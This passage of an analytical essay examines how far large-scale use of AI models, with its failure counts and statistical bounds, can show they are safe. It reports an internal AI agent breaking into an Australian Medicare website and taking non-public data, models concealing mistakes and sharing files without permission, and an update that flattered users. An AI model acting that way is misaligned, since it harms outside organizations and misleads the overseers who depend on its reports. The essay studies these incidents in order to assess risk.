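Billions of uses can also reveal small changes in failure rates. Suppose an update raises the rate of garbled replies from 10 to 11 per million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a comparison needs about 165 million messages on each version, or about two hours of ChatGPT's traffic for both together.

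Real use also solves much of the problem of untested situations. A kind of request that makes up one message in 10 million would almost certainly be missing from an evaluation set of 10,000, but it arrives about 400 times a day. Users bring their own languages, misspellings and attempts to get around the rules, in their real proportions. If a model visibly did something appalling once in 10 million ordinary conversations, people would soon find out.

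### One fault in every copy

The calculations so far treat each message as an independent trial, but every user of a given model version talks to copies of the same system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If each sent 25 messages a week, they would have sent about 5 billion in those three days.

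OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI had also given users' ratings a larger role in training, and people tend to rate agreeable replies highly.

A trial on 1% of today's users for one day would cover 40 million messages. If no failures appeared, it would put an upper bound of about 1 in 13 million on the rate of any visible failure. But the people who were flattered liked it, so a larger trial would have produced more good ratings.

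When the danger comes from updates, each update is a single trial, however many messages it handles. A company that has released 60 updates without a serious fault can put the chance of a serious fault in the next one below 5%. If one of the 60 had a serious fault, that bound rises to about 8%.

Suppose a service works perfectly except on about 1 day in 1,000, when a bad update makes it fail on 1 reply in 1,000. Its long-run failure rate is one in a million, but it has a 69% chance of going a year without a failure. If it gave 1.5 trillion replies in that year, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 2 in a trillion, a bound about 500,000 times too low. On a bad day, it would fail about 4 million times.

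If failures occur separately, a company has time to notice the first few and fix the cause. A failure that affects many users at the same time can do most of its damage before anyone responds, so the harm depends heavily on how many people receive an update at once and how fast the company can withdraw it.

### Eighty-three days

Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the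 Australian parliament.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there opened the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

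OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay but also said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. For almost eight weeks, neither OpenAI nor the agency that ran the website had a record of any failure.

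As with the hip implants, an assessor should therefore leave the latest period of use out of a failure-free record. This matters most for products whose use is growing fast. If the use of an agent doubles every three months, nearly half of all its use to date falls within the last 83 days, the time from the Medicare breach to OpenAI's email. Leaving those days out almost doubles the bound.

The Medicare breach was one of many. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to find out how far the problem went (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*, 2026).

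If the notices came from the same review of billions of runs, there was at most about one affected organization for every 20 million runs. That would be a very low rate, but there were still more than 100 organizations to warn. It would also be a poor estimate of how the agents behave, because the review was incomplete and only runs with internet access could have affected outsiders.

In September 2026 OpenAI also began publishing regular accounts of such behavior, releasing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports covering the previous six months. The reports describe models concealing mistakes, uploading files to the internet so that they could cite them, and sharing files without permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI says the reports are not evidence of how often its models misbehave. Estimating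 that would also require knowing how much the models were used and what share of incidents was detected.

### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

A failure rate treats all failures of the chosen kind alike. The expected loss also depends on how bad each one is:

expected loss = number of uses × failure rate × average loss per failure

A record with no failures puts an upper bound on how often failures happen, but not on how much each one costs. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 trillion uses and costs $1 trillion. A service with a trillion uses a year would have about a 90% chance of a year without that failure, yet its expected loss would be $100 billion a year. If another failure happened once in 1,000 uses and cost $1, the service would lose $1 billion a year to it and record it a billion times a year.

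A record that contains failures can also be a poor guide to the average loss. In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in size makes losses only five times rarer.

| Loss per failure | Failures a year on average | Expected loss a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $1 million | about 100% |
| $10,000 | 200 | $2 million | about 100% |
| $100,000 | 40 | $4 million | about 100% |
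| $1 million | 8 | $8 million | about 100% |
| $10 million | 1.6 | $16 million | 80% |
| $100 million | 0.32 | $32 million | 27% |
| $1 billion | 0.064 | $64 million | 6% |
| $10 billion | 0.013 | $128 million | 1% |

In two years out of three, no loss exceeds $10 million. Averaging only those years gives an expected loss of about $31 million a year. The three rarest kinds of loss add $224 million a year, about seven times as much. Another row for losses of $100 billion would add $256 million a year, so the total depends mainly on where the table stops, and the record of smaller losses is not enough to determine where it should stop. If losses became more than ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, small losses would make up most of the total and the record would be a good guide to it.

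How rare a failure must be depends on what the system is able to do. The FAA, for example, allows a catastrophic failure condition only a ten-thousandth of the probability of a major one. For an AI system, the most important consideration is what it can access. The Medicare agent found a way to make a server carry out its instructions, and that server held statistics. The same kind of mistake on a system controlling payments or a power supply would have had far worse results.

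By December 2026 OpenAI was extending Dots, an agent that uses a computer and connected apps to prepare documents and write software, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). Each new permission given to such an agent can raise the largest possible loss before any failure appears in the record. A spending limit or a ban on certain commands can reduce the expected loss more than years of further use without failures.

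### Is safe mass use strong evidence?

Widespread use gives people a good case for finding current models reassuring. More than a billion people use them each week, and many deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, which makes this a far larger and more realistic test than any laboratory could run. Critics who expected ordinary conversations with these models to end in disaster at any appreciable rate should have changed their minds by now. Whether the evidence extends to more capable models is a separate dispute that does not affect the case for current ones.

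This argument is persuasive for chat harms that users or the company can see. The most serious objection is that some harms are invisible in any single conversation. Suppose a chatbot's manner made its users 1% more likely to take their own lives. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 1.2 billion people would normally have about 108,000 suicides a year, and the chatbot would add about 1,080. Nobody could pick out the additional deaths from the total count.

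Even if the company gave a randomly chosen half of its users a harmless version for a year, and somehow learned of every death, it would have less than an even chance of confirming the effect. It would expect about 54,000 deaths in that half and 54,500 in the other, and chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 330. This example is hypothetical, and a chatbot that sends people to crisis helplines could equally be preventing a similar number of deaths. A 1% change in either direction would be consistent with everything a company could count.

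The argument is also weaker for agents than for chat. If Codex does about a billion tasks a year, ChatGPT handles more than 1,000 times as many messages, and each Codex task gives the model more opportunities to do damage than a message does. The agent that got into the Medicare site was not a public product, so clean use of ChatGPT could not have been evidence about its behavior.

An advocate could cite the agents' own record as reassurance about severity, but that record puts only a weak limit on the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations and regards the Hugging Face attack as the worst case so far. If none of 100 separate incidents was a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that such an incident becomes one. At that limit, 100 more incidents a year would lead to an average of three catastrophes a year. The bound also assumes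 that the incidents were independent and that OpenAI has found the worst of them, which it cannot know until it finishes its review.
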